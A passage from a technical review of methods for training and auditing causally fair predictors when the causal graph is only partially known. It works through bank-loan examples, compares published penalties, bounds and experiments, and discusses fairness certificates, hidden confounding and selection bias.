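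To compute the penalty, we need to know how the interventions affect Ŷ. Because Ŷ is a child of every feature in the enlarged graph, this effect is identified exactly when no undirected edge joins a variable we set to a variable we do not set. If such an edge A – V exists, the path A – V → Ŷ is causal in some graphs of the class and not in others.

This is stricter than the condition for an ordinary outcome. In the bank example where school had an undirected edge to religion and was related to loans only through religion, the total effect on loans was the same whichever way the edge pointed. If the software also takes school as an input, that creates a new path from school to the decision, so the edge's direction matters.

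Other undirected edges do no harm. Variables that undirected edges connect go into a group, or "bucket", and the buckets have a known causal order. For values v′ of the variables we do not set, the formula is

P(v′ | do(s)) = Π P(bucket | parents of the bucket)

where s contains the values we set and the product runs over the buckets of the remaining variables. If neighbourhood and employment have an undirected edge between them, for example, the developer estimates their joint distribution and never has to decide which causes which.

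An undirected edge between A and an admissible feature is also harmless, because the intervention sets both. Suppose the bank treats neighbourhood as admissible and uses the score 0.3 + 0.4C + 0.1A. With neighbourhood fixed, changing religion changes the score by 0.1 under both A → C and C → A. If neighbourhood is not admissible, the change is 0.34 under A → C and 0.10 under C → A.

Zuo and colleagues fit a conditional distribution for each bucket, generate artificial people under each value of A, and train a neural network on both the original data and the artificial people. In their simulations, some values of λ brought unfairness close to Fair's while keeping error close to that of a model without a fairness penalty. For these simulations, they derived the CPDAG from the true graph and added enough background knowledge to identify the effect. When they instead learned the graph with GES,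 for networks of 10 and 20 variables, the trade-off between error and unfairness followed a similar pattern.

Their credit-risk experiment shows the penalised model's main advantage over Fair. The protected attribute was age, and every other feature descended from it in the learned graph, so Fair had no features to use. The penalised model could still trade accuracy for fairness, measured by comparing borrowers aged 23 with borrowers aged 30. But age came first in time, so no undirected edge touched it, and the graph's remaining uncertainty did not affect the penalty.

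### What an average penalty permits

When the effect is not identified, Zuo and colleagues list the valid ways to orient the undirected edges connected to the variables they intervene on. Each orientation gives an MPDAG in which the effect is identified, and they penalise the average unfairness over these graphs.

Suppose there are K graphs, with unfairness u₁ to u_K, and the average is at most ε. Since unfairness cannot be negative, the largest value is at most the sum:

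max u_k ≤ u₁ + … + u_K ≤ Kε

One graph can reach this limit if the model is perfectly fair in all the others. With nine graphs and an average unfairness of 0.02, unfairness in the true graph could be as high as 0.18.

A small example shows that training can actually produce such a model. Let A have undirected edges to two features, X1 and X2, that are not adjacent to each other. This leaves three graphs, because X1 and X2 cannot both be parents of A. Suppose each feature rises by one when A rises by one, if A affects it at all. The effect of A on a score w₀A + w₁X1 + w₂X2 is then:

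| Graph | Effect of A on the score |
|---|---|
| A → X1 and A → X2 | w₀ + w₁ + w₂ |
| X1 → A → X2 | w₀ + w₂ |
| X2 → A → X1 | w₀ + w₁ |

Now take the score w(X1 − A). Its unfairness is w in the graph X1 → A → X2 and zero in the other two, where A affects X1. The average is w/3, so limiting the average to ε still allows an unfairness of 3ε in the first graph. If A had nine such neighbours instead of two, there would be ten graphs, and the same limit would allow an unfairness of 10ε, even if the score ignored the extra neighbours.

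A worst-case limit requires all three effects in the table to be at most ε in size. Subtracting the second from the first leaves w₁, so w₁ can be at most 2ε in size, and the same holds for w₂. This limit can sharply reduce accuracy. If the outcome is 2X1 + X2 plus noise and ε is 0.05, neither weight can exceed 0.1, so the model can predict almost nothing.

Zuo and colleagues tested the average penalty on four graphs with 2, 4, 2 and 9 possible orientations. At the same measured unfairness, models trained with this penalty did not always predict worse than models trained with the correct orientation. But Zuo and colleagues point out that the two kinds of model were trained with penalties on different measures. Keeping the average at a given level is easier than keeping the unfairness in the true graph at that level.

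### Training against the worst parent set

*A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the average with a maximum. It also avoids listing whole graphs, because the total effect, computed by parent adjustment, depends on the graph only through A's parents. If ten variables are all connected to each other by undirected edges, the class contains 3,628,800 graphs but only 512 possible parent sets for A.

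Their algorithm works as follows.

1. List the possible parent sets of A, using the local check from IDA. In an MPDAG, the check also has to exclude loops of three arrows.
2. For each parent set m, estimate every person's propensity e, the probability that A = 1 given those parents.
3. Use the propensities to estimate the effect τ of A on each person's prediction.
4. Update the predictor to reduce its squared error plus λ times the largest penalty over the parent sets, then return to step 3.

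For parent set m, the penalty is the average amount by which the estimated effects exceed the tolerance:

penalty_m = average of max(0, |τ_m| − ε)

For the bank's score 0.3 + 0.4C, A has two possible parent sets. If A has no parents, every propensity is one half, and the estimated average effect is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. If neighbourhood is the parent, non-followers in the north get four times the weight of those in the south, which removes the difference in neighbourhood between followers and non-followers, and the estimated effect is 0. The average penalty uses the mean of these two effects, 0.12, while the worst-case penalty uses the maximum, 0.24.

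The absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values, so the average effect under parent set m is at most ε + penalty_m in absolute value. If the penalty is small for every listed set, the average effect is small in every graph with one of those parent sets. For continuous predictions, this guarantee is weaker than interventional fairness, which requires equal distributions, not just equal averages.

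The individual effects in step 3 are less reliable than their average. In the method as Li and colleagues published it, a regression on all the features predicts f/e for people with A = 1 and −f/(1 − e) for people with A = 0, where f is the person's prediction. Suppose the bank's software gives everyone a score of 0.5 and A has no parents. The regression's target is then 1 for non-followers and −1 for followers. In the south, where 80% are non-followers, the regression returns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and in the north it returns −0.6. The average effect is correctly zero, but with ε = 0.05 the penalty is 0.55, even though the software treats everybody alike.

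Using only A's supposed parents in the regression would fix this. The error makes the penalty too large, so the limit on the average effect still holds, but it can reduce accuracy by pushing predictions towards zero.

Li and colleagues motivate their method with the two-feature example in which A actually affects both X1 and X2. They note that a predictor based on X1 − X2 is perfectly fair because A's effects cancel, and that Fair would miss it. But knowing that the effects cancel requires knowing the graph. When A rises by one, X1 − X2 falls by one under X1 → A → X2 and rises by one under X2 → A → X1. A worst-case penalty over the class would therefore rule out this predictor.

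The simulations used graphs learned from 1,000 records with the PC algorithm. The following results are for the lower of two noise levels. Unfairness is the root mean squared difference between predictions under the two values of A, so these figures are not comparable with an MMD.

| Model | RMSE, 10 variables | Unfairness, 10 variables | RMSE, 40 variables | Unfairness, 40 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
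| Full | 0.576 | 0.195 | 0.538 | 0.067 |
| Fair | 0.747 | 0.128 | 0.630 | 0.038 |
| Zuo and colleagues | 0.644 | 0.137 | 0.609 | 0.040 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.623 | 0.119 | 0.606 | 0.036 |

The worst-case method has the lowest unfairness of these models at both sizes, but with ten variables it removes only 39% of the full model's unfairness. Its differences from the other fair models are also much smaller than the standard deviations, which for unfairness are at least 0.175 with ten variables.

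A likely reason for the remaining unfairness is that the list of parent sets was often wrong. Li and colleagues report that the algorithm found on average only 26.5% of the correct adjustment sets without background knowledge, and 40% when given half of the true arrows. A maximum over the wrong sets can be smaller than the unfairness in the true graph, so the "worst case" is only the worst among the graphs that causal discovery kept.

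The tests on real datasets provide little evidence about the maximum. For COMPAS and Adult, the researchers assumed that race and sex have no causes, which leaves a single parent set. Only the third dataset, on Open University students, allowed the protected attribute, disability, to have parents. Unfairness on that dataset was 0.024, compared with 0.027 for the method of Zuo and colleagues and 0.031 for a model that ignored disability. For all three datasets, the "true" graph was a random draw from the learned class.

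### Grouping variables to learn a more reliable graph

Chikahara tries to improve the list by learning a simpler graph. The analyst first groups the variables into clusters, such as several test scores or several facts about a person's family. An arrow from one cluster to another means at least one variable in the first directly affects at least one in the second. With 45 variables, the PC algorithm starts by testing 990 pairs, but grouping them into 15 clusters of three reduces this to 105. Testing whole clusters together can also help detect weak relations.

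The grouping must not create a loop. If parents' income affects neighbourhood and neighbourhood affects the applicant's own income, putting both incomes in one cluster creates arrows in both directions between that cluster and neighbourhood. Choosing an acceptable grouping therefore requires some causal knowledge.

Clusters also make it harder to read independences from the graph. Suppose religion affects one variable in a cluster, and another variable in that cluster, unrelated to the first, affects credit score. The cluster graph shows a chain from religion to credit score, even though religion and credit score are independent. The algorithm that learns the cluster graph therefore also records which triples of clusters can pass on an association.

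Chikahara uses this information to list A's possible parent clusters. Two clusters that are not adjacent can both be parents if they are independent in the data even with A held fixed. If the parents do not block every non-causal path, an algorithm looks for more clusters to adjust for. If it fails, it splits the problematic clusters and learns the graph again, in the worst case repeating this until every variable is its own cluster.

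The penalty compares the distributions of predictions under all values of A. If A consists of three yes-or-no attributes, it has eight values and 28 pairs to compare. Chikahara instead compares each of the eight distributions with their average, which gives the same total up to a constant factor. Similarly, for a set of numbers, the sum of squared differences between all pairs is a multiple of the sum of squared distances from the mean.

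The method then takes the largest penalty over the adjustment sets, or rather a smooth approximation to it called Mellowmax. For M sets with unfairness u₁ to u_M, this is

(1/ω) × ln((e^(ωu₁) + … + e^(ωu_M)) / M)

A large ω gives nearly the maximum, and a small ω gives nearly the average. Chikahara sets ω to 10 in all experiments. The table shows the effect when there are two graphs and the model is perfectly fair in one of them.

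| Unfairness in the other graph | Average | Mellowmax with ω = 10 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.04 |
| 0.24 | 0.120 | 0.179 | 0.24 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.931 | 1.00 |

If the penalties are about as large as the unfairness reported in the experiments, this method is closer to averaging than its description suggests. The penalty falls further below the worst case as the number of sets grows. With 64 sets, as in one dense simulated graph, an unfairness of 0.3 under one set and zero under the rest gives a Mellowmax penalty of only 0.026.

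For the main experiment, Chikahara generated 20 datasets of 5,000 records at each size and grouped the variables at random. The largest linear case had 15 clusters, with these results (mean ± standard deviation):

| Model | RMSE | Unfairness (MMD) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.554 ± 0.210 | 0.081 ± 0.117 |
| Without A | 0.793 ± 0.120 | 0.046 ± 0.104 |
| Zuo and colleagues | 0.671 ± 0.044 | 0.040 ± 0.011 |
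| Li and colleagues | 0.764 ± 0.049 | 0.052 ± 0.052 |
| Chikahara | 0.669 ± 0.171 | 0.020 ± 0.036 |

The cluster method has half the average unfairness of the next best model in this table, with about the same error. But the standard deviation of its unfairness is almost twice the mean. Since unfairness cannot be negative, at least one of the 20 datasets must have had an unfairness of about 0.08, as much as the full model's average. The method's advantage was also much smaller with five clusters, where its unfairness was 0.060, compared with 0.069 for each of the other two methods.

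On denser graphs with 15 clusters, the method of Zuo and colleagues had an unfairness of 0.302, five times that of the model without a fairness penalty. Chikahara says this is because the method cannot handle undirected edges at A. That description leaves out the method's averaging over orientations, so the result is not clear evidence against averaging. It does show that penalizing the wrong effect can make a model less fair than using no penalty.

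Chikahara also tested groupings that created loops. With five clusters, unfairness was 0.072, about the same as for a model that left out A (0.071), and with ten it was slightly higher (0.041 compared with 0.034). The method still worked to some extent, but clustering lost most of its benefit.

### Admissible features that share a cause with the prediction

Li and colleagues suggest that their method extends to admissible features by treating them as additional protected attributes. Chikahara also uses one adjustment set for both the protected attribute A and the admissible features. Using a single set can fail when A affects a cause of the admissible feature.

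Suppose a construction company treats strength as admissible. Sex affects how much a person has trained, training affects strength, and the hiring software scores applicants on both training and strength. If we intervene to hold strength fixed, sex still affects the score through training, and this influence is unfair. Training also confounds strength and the score, so the analyst has to adjust for it. But comparing men and women with the same training removes the unfair influence.

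No single adjustment set avoids both problems, but the bucket formula of Zuo and colleagues does, because it first generates training from each value of sex and then sets strength without changing training. When the effect is identified, their method can therefore handle some cases that the adjustment methods cannot.

### Bounds on a counterfactual

Interventional fairness can miss discrimination that cancels out between subgroups. Su and colleagues instead limit counterfactual unfairness within a context Z = z, which describes a subgroup or, if Z contains all the features, one individual. This unfairness depends on the probability that people with A = a′ and Z = z would have received a given prediction if their attribute A had been a.

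Their main proposition says that this probability is identified whenever Z contains no definite or possible descendant of A. It gives the formula

P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a′, Z = z) = Σ P(a′, x) × P(y | a, x) / P(a′, z)

where the sum runs over the features outside Z. The bank's chain A → C → Ŷ is a quick test. Let the software use the score 0.3 + 0.4C as the probability of approval, let Z be empty, and ask how followers (A = 0) would have fared as non-followers (A = 1). The formula gives

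0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38

This equals the followers' actual approval rate, so the printed formula gives an unfairness of 0. The correct value is 0.24, because if they had not been followers, 80% of them would have lived in the south and 62% would have been approved.

The error arises because the formula changes A but leaves every feature at its actual value, which measures only the direct effect. For a known graph without hidden common causes, a correct formula separates the non-descendants N from the descendants D:

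P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a′, Z = z) = Σ P(n | a′, z) × P(d | a, n) × P(y | a, n, d)

This keeps the non-descendants as they are for people with A = a′ and draws new values for the descendants under A = a. In the example it gives 0.62.

The identification claim still fails with the corrected formula. If the edge between religion (A) and neighbourhood (C) is undirected, an empty context satisfies the condition because it contains no descendants. But the same data give an answer of 0.62 under A → C and 0.38 under C → A. The proposition as printed therefore cannot support a claim of counterfactual fairness when A has an undirected edge.

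When the context contains possible descendants, Su and colleagues bound the prediction. For each subset of the possible descendants in Z, they suppose that A affects its members and compute the prediction using the values those members would have under the intervention. The smallest and largest results are the bounds. The number of subsets doubles with each possible descendant, so ten give 1,024. The method finds the candidates with independence tests around A, so it does not have to list every graph.

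Some of these subsets may be impossible. When the bank's graph has undirected edges connecting religion to both neighbourhood and school, at least one of the two descends from religion in every graph in the class, but the method also includes the case where neither does. This can make the bounds wider than necessary.

The bounds can also be too narrow, because a graph does not determine what would have happened to one person. If religion influences neighbourhood, the probability that the refused follower in the north would have been approved as a non-follower could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1. Su and colleagues describe estimating counterfactuals by regressing the possible descendants on A. Such a regression puts 80% of non-followers in the south, which gives an upper bound of 0.8, although the true value could be 1.

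They check their bounds on one simulated graph with 20 variables and 40 arrows. The context consists of two binary variables, which define four subgroups.

| Subgroup | Range between the bounds | True unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.173 to 0.446 | 0.186 |
| 2 | −0.098 to 0.188 | −0.055 |
| 3 | −0.023 to 0.232 | 0.211 |
| 4 | −0.102 to 0.197 | 0.146 |

The true value lies within the bounds in all four cases. However, three of the intervals include zero, so an auditor could establish unfairness only in the first subgroup, even though the third has the largest true unfairness. The auditor also could not clear any subgroup at a tolerance of 0.05, because every interval extends beyond it. Four intervals from one graph are too few to show that the bounds hold in general.

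To make predictions fairer, Su and colleagues train an ordinary classifier and then change some of its outputs at random. They choose the probability of each final prediction for every combination of features, attribute and original prediction, minimising errors while keeping the bounds within a tolerance, by default 0.05. If all the variables are binary, 18 features together with A and the original prediction have more than a million combinations, so 1,400 training records can cover only a small fraction of them.

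### The test with corrupted graphs

Su and colleagues also tested what happens when the graph is wrong. They randomly removed or reversed 20% to 60% of the arrows (8 to 24) in true graphs with 20 variables and 40 arrows, then compared their method with Fair and with the method of Zuo and colleagues. All three methods became less accurate and less fair as the share of wrong arrows rose, but Su and colleagues' method deteriorated much less.

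They explain this by saying that it relies only on the edges around A, but that can be only part of the reason. A variable in these graphs has four edges on average, and if errors occur independently, all four remain correct with probability 0.8⁴ = 41% at the lowest error rate and 0.4⁴ = 3% at the highest. The independence tests probably help too, because they use the data to check which features depend on A.

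Random corruption also differs from the errors that causal discovery algorithms make. These algorithms tend to miss weak relations, and one faulty test can reverse several arrows together. The experiment shows that the method tolerates scattered mistakes better than its competitors, but it measures only accuracy and unfairness, not how often the bounds still contained the true value, which an auditor would need to know.

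### Guarantees and costs compared

The methods limit different kinds of unfairness, and each limit depends on something that the training procedure cannot check.

| Method | What it limits | How it combines graphs | What can defeat the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | The change in each person's score | Adds a penalty for each hand-made model | The right model is not on the list |
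| Zuo and colleagues | The distance between distributions of predictions | Uses one effect if identified, otherwise an average | A violation in one graph up to K times the average |
| Li and colleagues | The average effect on predictions | Takes the maximum over parent sets | The true parent set is missing |
| Chikahara | The distance between distributions of predictions | Takes a smoothed maximum over adjustment sets | A grouping with loops, or too much smoothing |
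| Su and colleagues | The counterfactual gap in a subgroup | Takes bounds over sets of descendants | The omitted indirect effects, or unknown equations |

The last four also require data without hidden common causes and a learned graph that is correct near A. A large λ or a small tolerance cannot compensate for a graph missing from the class, because training does not account for unfairness under that graph.

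The 20-variable experiment by Su and colleagues is useful for comparing accuracy because it includes Fair and all three methods that work with ordinary CPDAGs.

| Model | Accuracy | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 85.7% | 0.211 |
| Fair | 79.5% | 0.057 |
| Zuo and colleagues | 83.4% | 0.136 |
| Li and colleagues | 83.6% | 0.166 |
| Su and colleagues | 83.5% | 0.044 |

Keeping all the features lowers accuracy by about two percentage points, compared with six for Fair. But the two methods for interventional fairness leave most of the unfairness in place, partly because the experiment measures counterfactual unfairness in subgroups, which these methods are not designed to limit.

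Papers also disagree about which of these two methods is fairer. Li and colleagues find their own method fairer than Zuo and colleagues' method on every synthetic regression setting in their main comparison. Su and colleagues find the opposite at all four graph sizes, as does Chikahara with 15 clusters. These tests use different measures, data and settings, so a developer cannot assume that taking the maximum will give a fairer model than taking the average.

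Even the method with the lowest unfairness in the table did not reliably meet its target. At the default tolerance of 0.05, Su and colleagues measured an average unfairness of 0.053 with 10 variables, 0.044 with 20, 0.068 with 30 and 0.059 with 40.

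## What a fairness certificate would have to establish

A regulator who has to approve a bank's software would want a limit on unfairness that holds in every graph still considered possible, with a stated probability of error. A low average unfairness in experiments would not be enough. None of the methods for partially known graphs provides a certificate of this kind.

### The certificate as a formula

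Let Ĉ be the class of DAGs that an algorithm learns from the data, and let U_G be the software's unfairness if graph G is true, for example the size of the total effect of A on its decisions. A certificate with limit ε and error probability δ requires that

P(U_G ≤ ε for every G in Ĉ) ≥ 1 − δ

U_G is a fixed number for each graph, so the probability is over the sample, which determines both the learned class and the estimates. An auditor would compute an upper confidence limit H_G for each graph and issue the certificate if the largest limit is at most ε.

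For applicants, only the unfairness under the true graph G* matters. A certificate can be false only if the class misses G* or if the unfairness under G* exceeds its limit. The probability of a false certificate is therefore at most

δ_graph + δ_est = P(G* is not in Ĉ) + P(U_G* > H_G*)

An auditor who permits an error of 5% could allot 2.5% to each term. Ordinary statistics can control δ_est, which doesn't grow with the size of the class because only the limit for the true graph has to be right. The first formula literally requires limits that hold for every graph at once, and these have a wider margin of error. With 512 possible parent sets for A, each limit could be allotted an error of only 2.5%/512, which about doubles the margin.

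The other term, δ_graph, is hard to establish, and a bootstrap frequency does not supply it. With the loan officers' ten-point bias and 395 records, PC misses the arrow from religion to loans in 78% of samples. If an auditor resamples the records, PC will on average miss the arrow in about 71% of the resamples, so the bootstrap gives about 71% support to a graph that omits the bias. Resampling also adds noise that doubles the variance of each test statistic. As a result, PC joins two independent variables in about 7% of resamples, although it should join them in 1% of samples at the 0.01 threshold. Valério and colleagues report 95% intervals over their pooled graphs without proving that such intervals contain the value under the true graph 95% of the time.

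An auditor can bound δ_graph by assuming a minimum strength for every relation. Suppose there are ten Gaussian variables, and every partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero is at least 0.1. If the auditor has 10,000 records and treats sample partial correlations below 0.05 as zero, each test has an error probability of at most 6 in 10 million. Even if the algorithm ran all 11,520 possible tests, δ_graph would be at most 0.7%. With 5,000 records, the same calculation gives an uninformative bound above 100%. The assumption is also doubtful, because nearly all the ten-variable models that Uhler and colleagues generated had a partial correlation below 0.1.

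### Three verdicts

Given the class of graphs, an auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The software is fair in all graphs if its largest unfairness across the class is at most ε, and unfair in all graphs if its smallest exceeds ε. Otherwise the verdict is undecided. The table applies this rule to the bank's total effects, assuming unlimited data.

| Decision rule | Unfairness across the class | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.25 |
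|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood has a tenth of its original weight | 0 to 0.024 | Fair in all | Fair in all |
| Neighbourhood only | 0 to 0.24 | Undecided | Fair in all |
| Neighbourhood and the ten-point bias | 0.10 to 0.34 | Unfair in all | Undecided |

At ε = 0.05, the auditor cannot reach a verdict on the bank that decides by neighbourhood alone, no matter how many records they collect. For the bank with biased officers, 5,000 records are enough for a verdict of unfair, but 395 are not.

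The verdict should use the absolute size of the effect in each graph instead of a single interval that merges them. If the biased bank preferred the north of the city, the total effect would be −0.14 under one graph and 0.10 under the other. Both effects are larger than 0.05 in absolute size, so the bank is unfair at ε = 0.05 under every graph in the class, although we can't tell which group it harms. An interval from −0.14 to 0.10 would make the verdict look undecided because it contains zero, even though no graph gives an effect near zero.

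### Dropping the assumption of no hidden common causes

Suppose parents' income, which the bank never recorded, influences both people's religion and where they live. The two are then correlated even if neither affects the other. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* gives an example in which an algorithm that assumes there are no hidden common causes draws an undirected edge between the two variables. Both ways of orienting that edge are wrong, so the true graph is missing from the class, and more records only make the algorithm produce the same error more consistently.

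FCI drops this assumption. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), which covers causal inference in general, describes how it works. FCI first joins every pair of variables with an edge that has a circle at each end. It deletes edges when it finds independences, then replaces circles with arrowheads and tails where its orientation rules allow. If every test is correct and faithfulness holds, the result is the right PAG (partial ancestral graph). The PAG's marks have the following meanings when nobody has been selected into or out of the data.

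| Mark at X on the edge between X and Z | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Arrowhead | X does not cause Z in any graph of the class |
| Tail | X causes Z in every graph, perhaps through other variables |
| Circle | X causes Z in some graphs but not in others |

An edge with arrowheads at both ends in a PAG means that neither variable causes the other, so they must share a hidden cause. The PAG does not show what that cause is. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) stresses this difference between detecting confounding and identifying the confounder.

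For the bank that decides by neighbourhood alone, the PAG is A ∘–∘ C ∘–∘ Y, in which every mark is a circle. The chain, the fork and the reversed chain remain possible, as do two patterns in which a hidden cause joins two adjacent variables. A hidden cause can also exist alongside an arrow. For example, religion may influence neighbourhood while parents' income influences both religion and neighbourhood.

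This widens the range of possible effects. Non-followers in the south make up 40% of all applicants, and they would still live there if everyone were a non-follower. It is unknown where the followers, who are half the applicants, would then live, so the share in the south would be between 40% and 90%. If everyone were a follower, it would be between 10% and 60%. The effect of religion on living in the south is between −0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying by the neighbourhood's effect on loans, 0.4, gives a total effect between −0.08 and 0.32, compared with 0 or 0.24 before. At ε = 0.25, the verdict changes from fair in all graphs to undecided.

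For the bank with biased officers, the same reasoning gives a range from −0.33 to 0.67, so the verdict at ε = 0.05 is no longer "unfair in all graphs". When the attribute and the decision each have two values and hidden causes may connect them in any way, this range is always 1 wide and contains zero.

Other variables can sometimes rule out a hidden common cause. Suppose an applicant's birthplace and their grandparents' religion are independent, both are associated with the applicant's religion, and both are independent of credit score given the applicant's religion. FCI then draws an arrow from religion to credit score. A hidden common cause of religion and credit score would make religion a collider, so conditioning on religion would connect birthplace with credit score. But the two are independent given religion, so religion must affect credit score, and the size of the effect is identified.

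When an effect is not identified, one can still bound it. *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (2026) describes an algorithm that derives such bounds from a PAG and the observed distribution. In fairness research, Zuo and colleagues named PAGs in 2022 as a direction for future work that they expected to be significantly more difficult. As of December 2026, there still seems to be no method for training fair predictors on PAGs. Methods that detect only direct discrimination can work with some hidden common causes, provided that no direct cause of the outcome is hidden.

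The predictor that uses only definite non-descendants of A would still work in principle when there are hidden causes, because changing A leaves its non-descendants unchanged even if they share hidden causes with it. But each extra circle in the graph, which marks an undetermined edge endpoint, could force the predictor to drop a feature. Training against the worst case is harder to adapt, because adjusting for the recorded parents of A no longer removes all the confounding.

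### How much confounding a verdict can withstand

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to change a conclusion. In the bank's chain, followers and non-followers differ by 60 percentage points in how often they live in the south. If hidden causes account for a part b of this difference, the total effect on loans is

0.4 × (0.6 − b)

The effect falls to 0.05 when b is 0.475. Hidden causes would therefore have to account for at least 79% of the difference for the bank to count as fair. Someone who knows the city could judge whether that is plausible, even without knowing what the hidden causes are.

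Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, developed such an analysis for counterfactual fairness. In their main example, a model predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades (G) and entrance test scores (L), with race as the protected attribute. The analysis has four steps.

1. Fit equations for G and L as if there were no hidden causes, and train a predictor on the residuals.
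2. Refit the equations with an assumed correlation p between the background terms of G and L.
3. Use the refitted equations to compute each student's grades and test score under a different race.
4. Convert these back into residuals with the original equations, and record the squared change in the prediction.

The average over all students is the counterfactual unfairness. The analyst sets a confounding budget, p_max, and looks for the worst case within it. With two features, the worst case is at p_max. With more features, not every combination of correlations is possible. For instance, if two background terms are uncorrelated with each other, a third cannot have a correlation above 0.71 with both. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore search for the worst valid combination by gradient ascent.

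On the law school data, unfairness rose noticeably as p moved away from zero, rose only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose sharply again. The suspected causes are a slight misfit of the model for the first rise and numerical instability for the last. A survey of British health service staff, with three satisfaction scores as features, gave a similar curve. On both datasets, two ordinary predictors, one with race and one without, were more unfair than the fair predictor at any level of confounding.

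That comparison is weaker than it looks. For the ordinary predictors, Kilbertus and colleagues measured how far the predictions were from those of the fair predictor, not how the predictions change with race. A model that is simply more accurate would also score badly on this measure.

The analysis also leaves out the most dangerous kind of confounding, which a linear version makes clear. Let G = αA + ε_G and L = βA + γG + ε_L, and suppose a hidden cause makes the background terms correlated, so that ε_L = kε_G + η with η independent of the rest. Substituting ε_G = G − αA gives

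L = (β − kα)A + (γ + k)G + η

An analyst who ignores the hidden cause gets both coefficients wrong, but together they still give the correct total effect of A on L, (β − kα) + (γ + k)α = β + γα. The residuals therefore stay the same when A changes, and the predictor is perfectly fair for any correlation. In this setting, a hidden cause shared by two features can make the predictor unfair only if the equations are nonlinear or the fit is imperfect.

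A hidden cause shared by the protected attribute A and a feature can lead to overcorrection. Suppose two groups' average test scores differ by 0.5 standard deviations, of which A causes 0.2 and a hidden cause the other 0.3. Subtracting the whole gap leaves a supposedly fair residual that changes by 0.3 when A changes. The budget of Kilbertus and colleagues includes only correlations among the features, so it does not cover this case. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) derives bounds on path-specific effects that allow A to share hidden causes with the mediators, the other covariates or the outcome.

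Both works assume that the rest of the graph is known, while audits over many graphs assume that nothing is hidden. A certificate would have to combine the two by limiting the worst case over both the graph and the confounding:

max over G in Ĉ, max over |p| ≤ p_max, of U_{G,p} ≤ ε

Here p should include correlations with the background term of A. The data cannot determine p_max, so the certificate would have to state it along with ε and δ.

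### People missing from the data

A certificate also has to say whom it covers. Fawkes and colleagues argue that anyone who uses a causal model with independent background terms and no causes of A should justify one of three claims about the data:

- The dataset covers the whole population, as a census does.
- People entered it in a way that depends neither on any feature that A affects nor on A together with other features, for example by random sampling.
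- Selection does depend on them in one of these ways, but the effects happen to balance exactly.

Law school applicants are only part of the population, and whether someone applies depends on their grades and test score, which are both effects of sex in the usual model. The only remaining possibility is exact balance, and there is no obvious reason for it.

Analysts can apply the test that ruled out such a model for Adult to other datasets too. For sex, no model of this kind has the right counterfactuals if women with some set of features x enter the dataset with a probability above

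[P(woman | in dataset) × P(man)] / [P(man | in dataset) × P(woman)]

This threshold is 0.475 for Adult, 0.753 for the law school data and 0.421 for German Credit, a dataset on borrowers. Passing does not show that a dataset's model is right.

If the model is wrong, the background terms depend on A in some unknown way, and the data no longer determine even a group's average counterfactual. Fawkes and colleagues point out that published path-specific analyses of the Adult dataset lack the conditions that would guarantee their estimates.

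FCI can allow for selection, but its conclusions are then weaker. A tail at X on the edge between X and Z means only that X causes Z or causes people to enter the dataset. Race could have a tail on its edge to a decision just because it affects who gets arrested. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) develops a general theory of which effects one can still identify from such graphs.

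Outside data can help more directly. In the county where police arrested 30% of younger and 10% of older members of the first group, an analyst could weight each defendant by one over the arrest rate for their race and age. Younger people make up 75% of that group's defendants and older people 25%, but the weights would give the two age groups equal total weight, matching their equal shares among residents. The false link between race and age would then disappear. This method requires arrest rates by race and age, and it fails if arrests also depend on something unrecorded.

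### Tests that assume the answer

Since nobody knows the true graph of a real dataset, researchers must choose one before they can measure counterfactual unfairness. Su and colleagues draw theirs at random from the learned CPDAG. Under these graphs, their method has an unfairness of 0.043 on Adult, 0.048 on COMPAS and 0.037 on a public health insurance dataset. A model that uses every feature has an unfairness of 0.193, 0.232 and 0.247 on the same datasets.

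The test is circular because it draws the "true" graph from the learned class, so the class always contains that graph and δ_graph is zero by construction. The test can show that the training works when causal discovery has succeeded, and it can expose methods that fail even then, but it does not measure how often causal discovery succeeds. Drawing the graph at random is also a lenient way to test a worst-case method. In the bank's three-graph class, religion affects loans in only one graph, so software that uses neighbourhood alone would pass two times out of three.

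Chikahara took the reference graphs for Adult, German Credit and a dataset on Open University students from earlier papers. This is a better test, because the learned class can be inconsistent with the reference graph. On German Credit, Chikahara's method had an unfairness of 0.065, compared with 0.173 for a model without a fairness penalty. On Adult, it had an unfairness of 0.014 and the two rival methods each had 0.015, but this difference of 0.001 is far smaller than the variation between runs.

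A published causal graph is itself an assumption. The evaluation also uses the same kind of weighted estimate as the training penalty, and both ignore hidden common causes, so they could share an error that the test would not reveal. The test can show that a model stays reasonably fair under a graph it was not trained on. It would be more convincing if it measured unfairness under several published graphs that disagree about the protected attribute.

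Neither test replaces one in which the answer is known independently. In simulations from known graphs, for example, a researcher can measure δ_graph directly for that kind of data by counting how often the learned class does not contain the true graph.

### Limiting what an audit may claim

*Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a result like this reaches people other than the analyst. A manager may read "no causal path found" as "race has no effect". The paper demonstrates the problem by running PC, FCI and GES on the Adult dataset and looking for directed paths to income.

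| Algorithm | Result |
|---|---|
| PC | A direct arrow from sex, and further paths through marital status, family relationship, type of employer and working hours |
| GES | A direct arrow from sex, but no directed path from race |
| FCI | A fully directed path from marital status only |

A path is therefore visible if the algorithm returns it with every arrow directed, absent if the learned graph does not contain it, and unresolved if the graph leaves its direction open, as FCI's graph does here for race, sex and age. Zanna and colleagues insist that neither an absent nor an unresolved path is evidence that the attribute has no influence.

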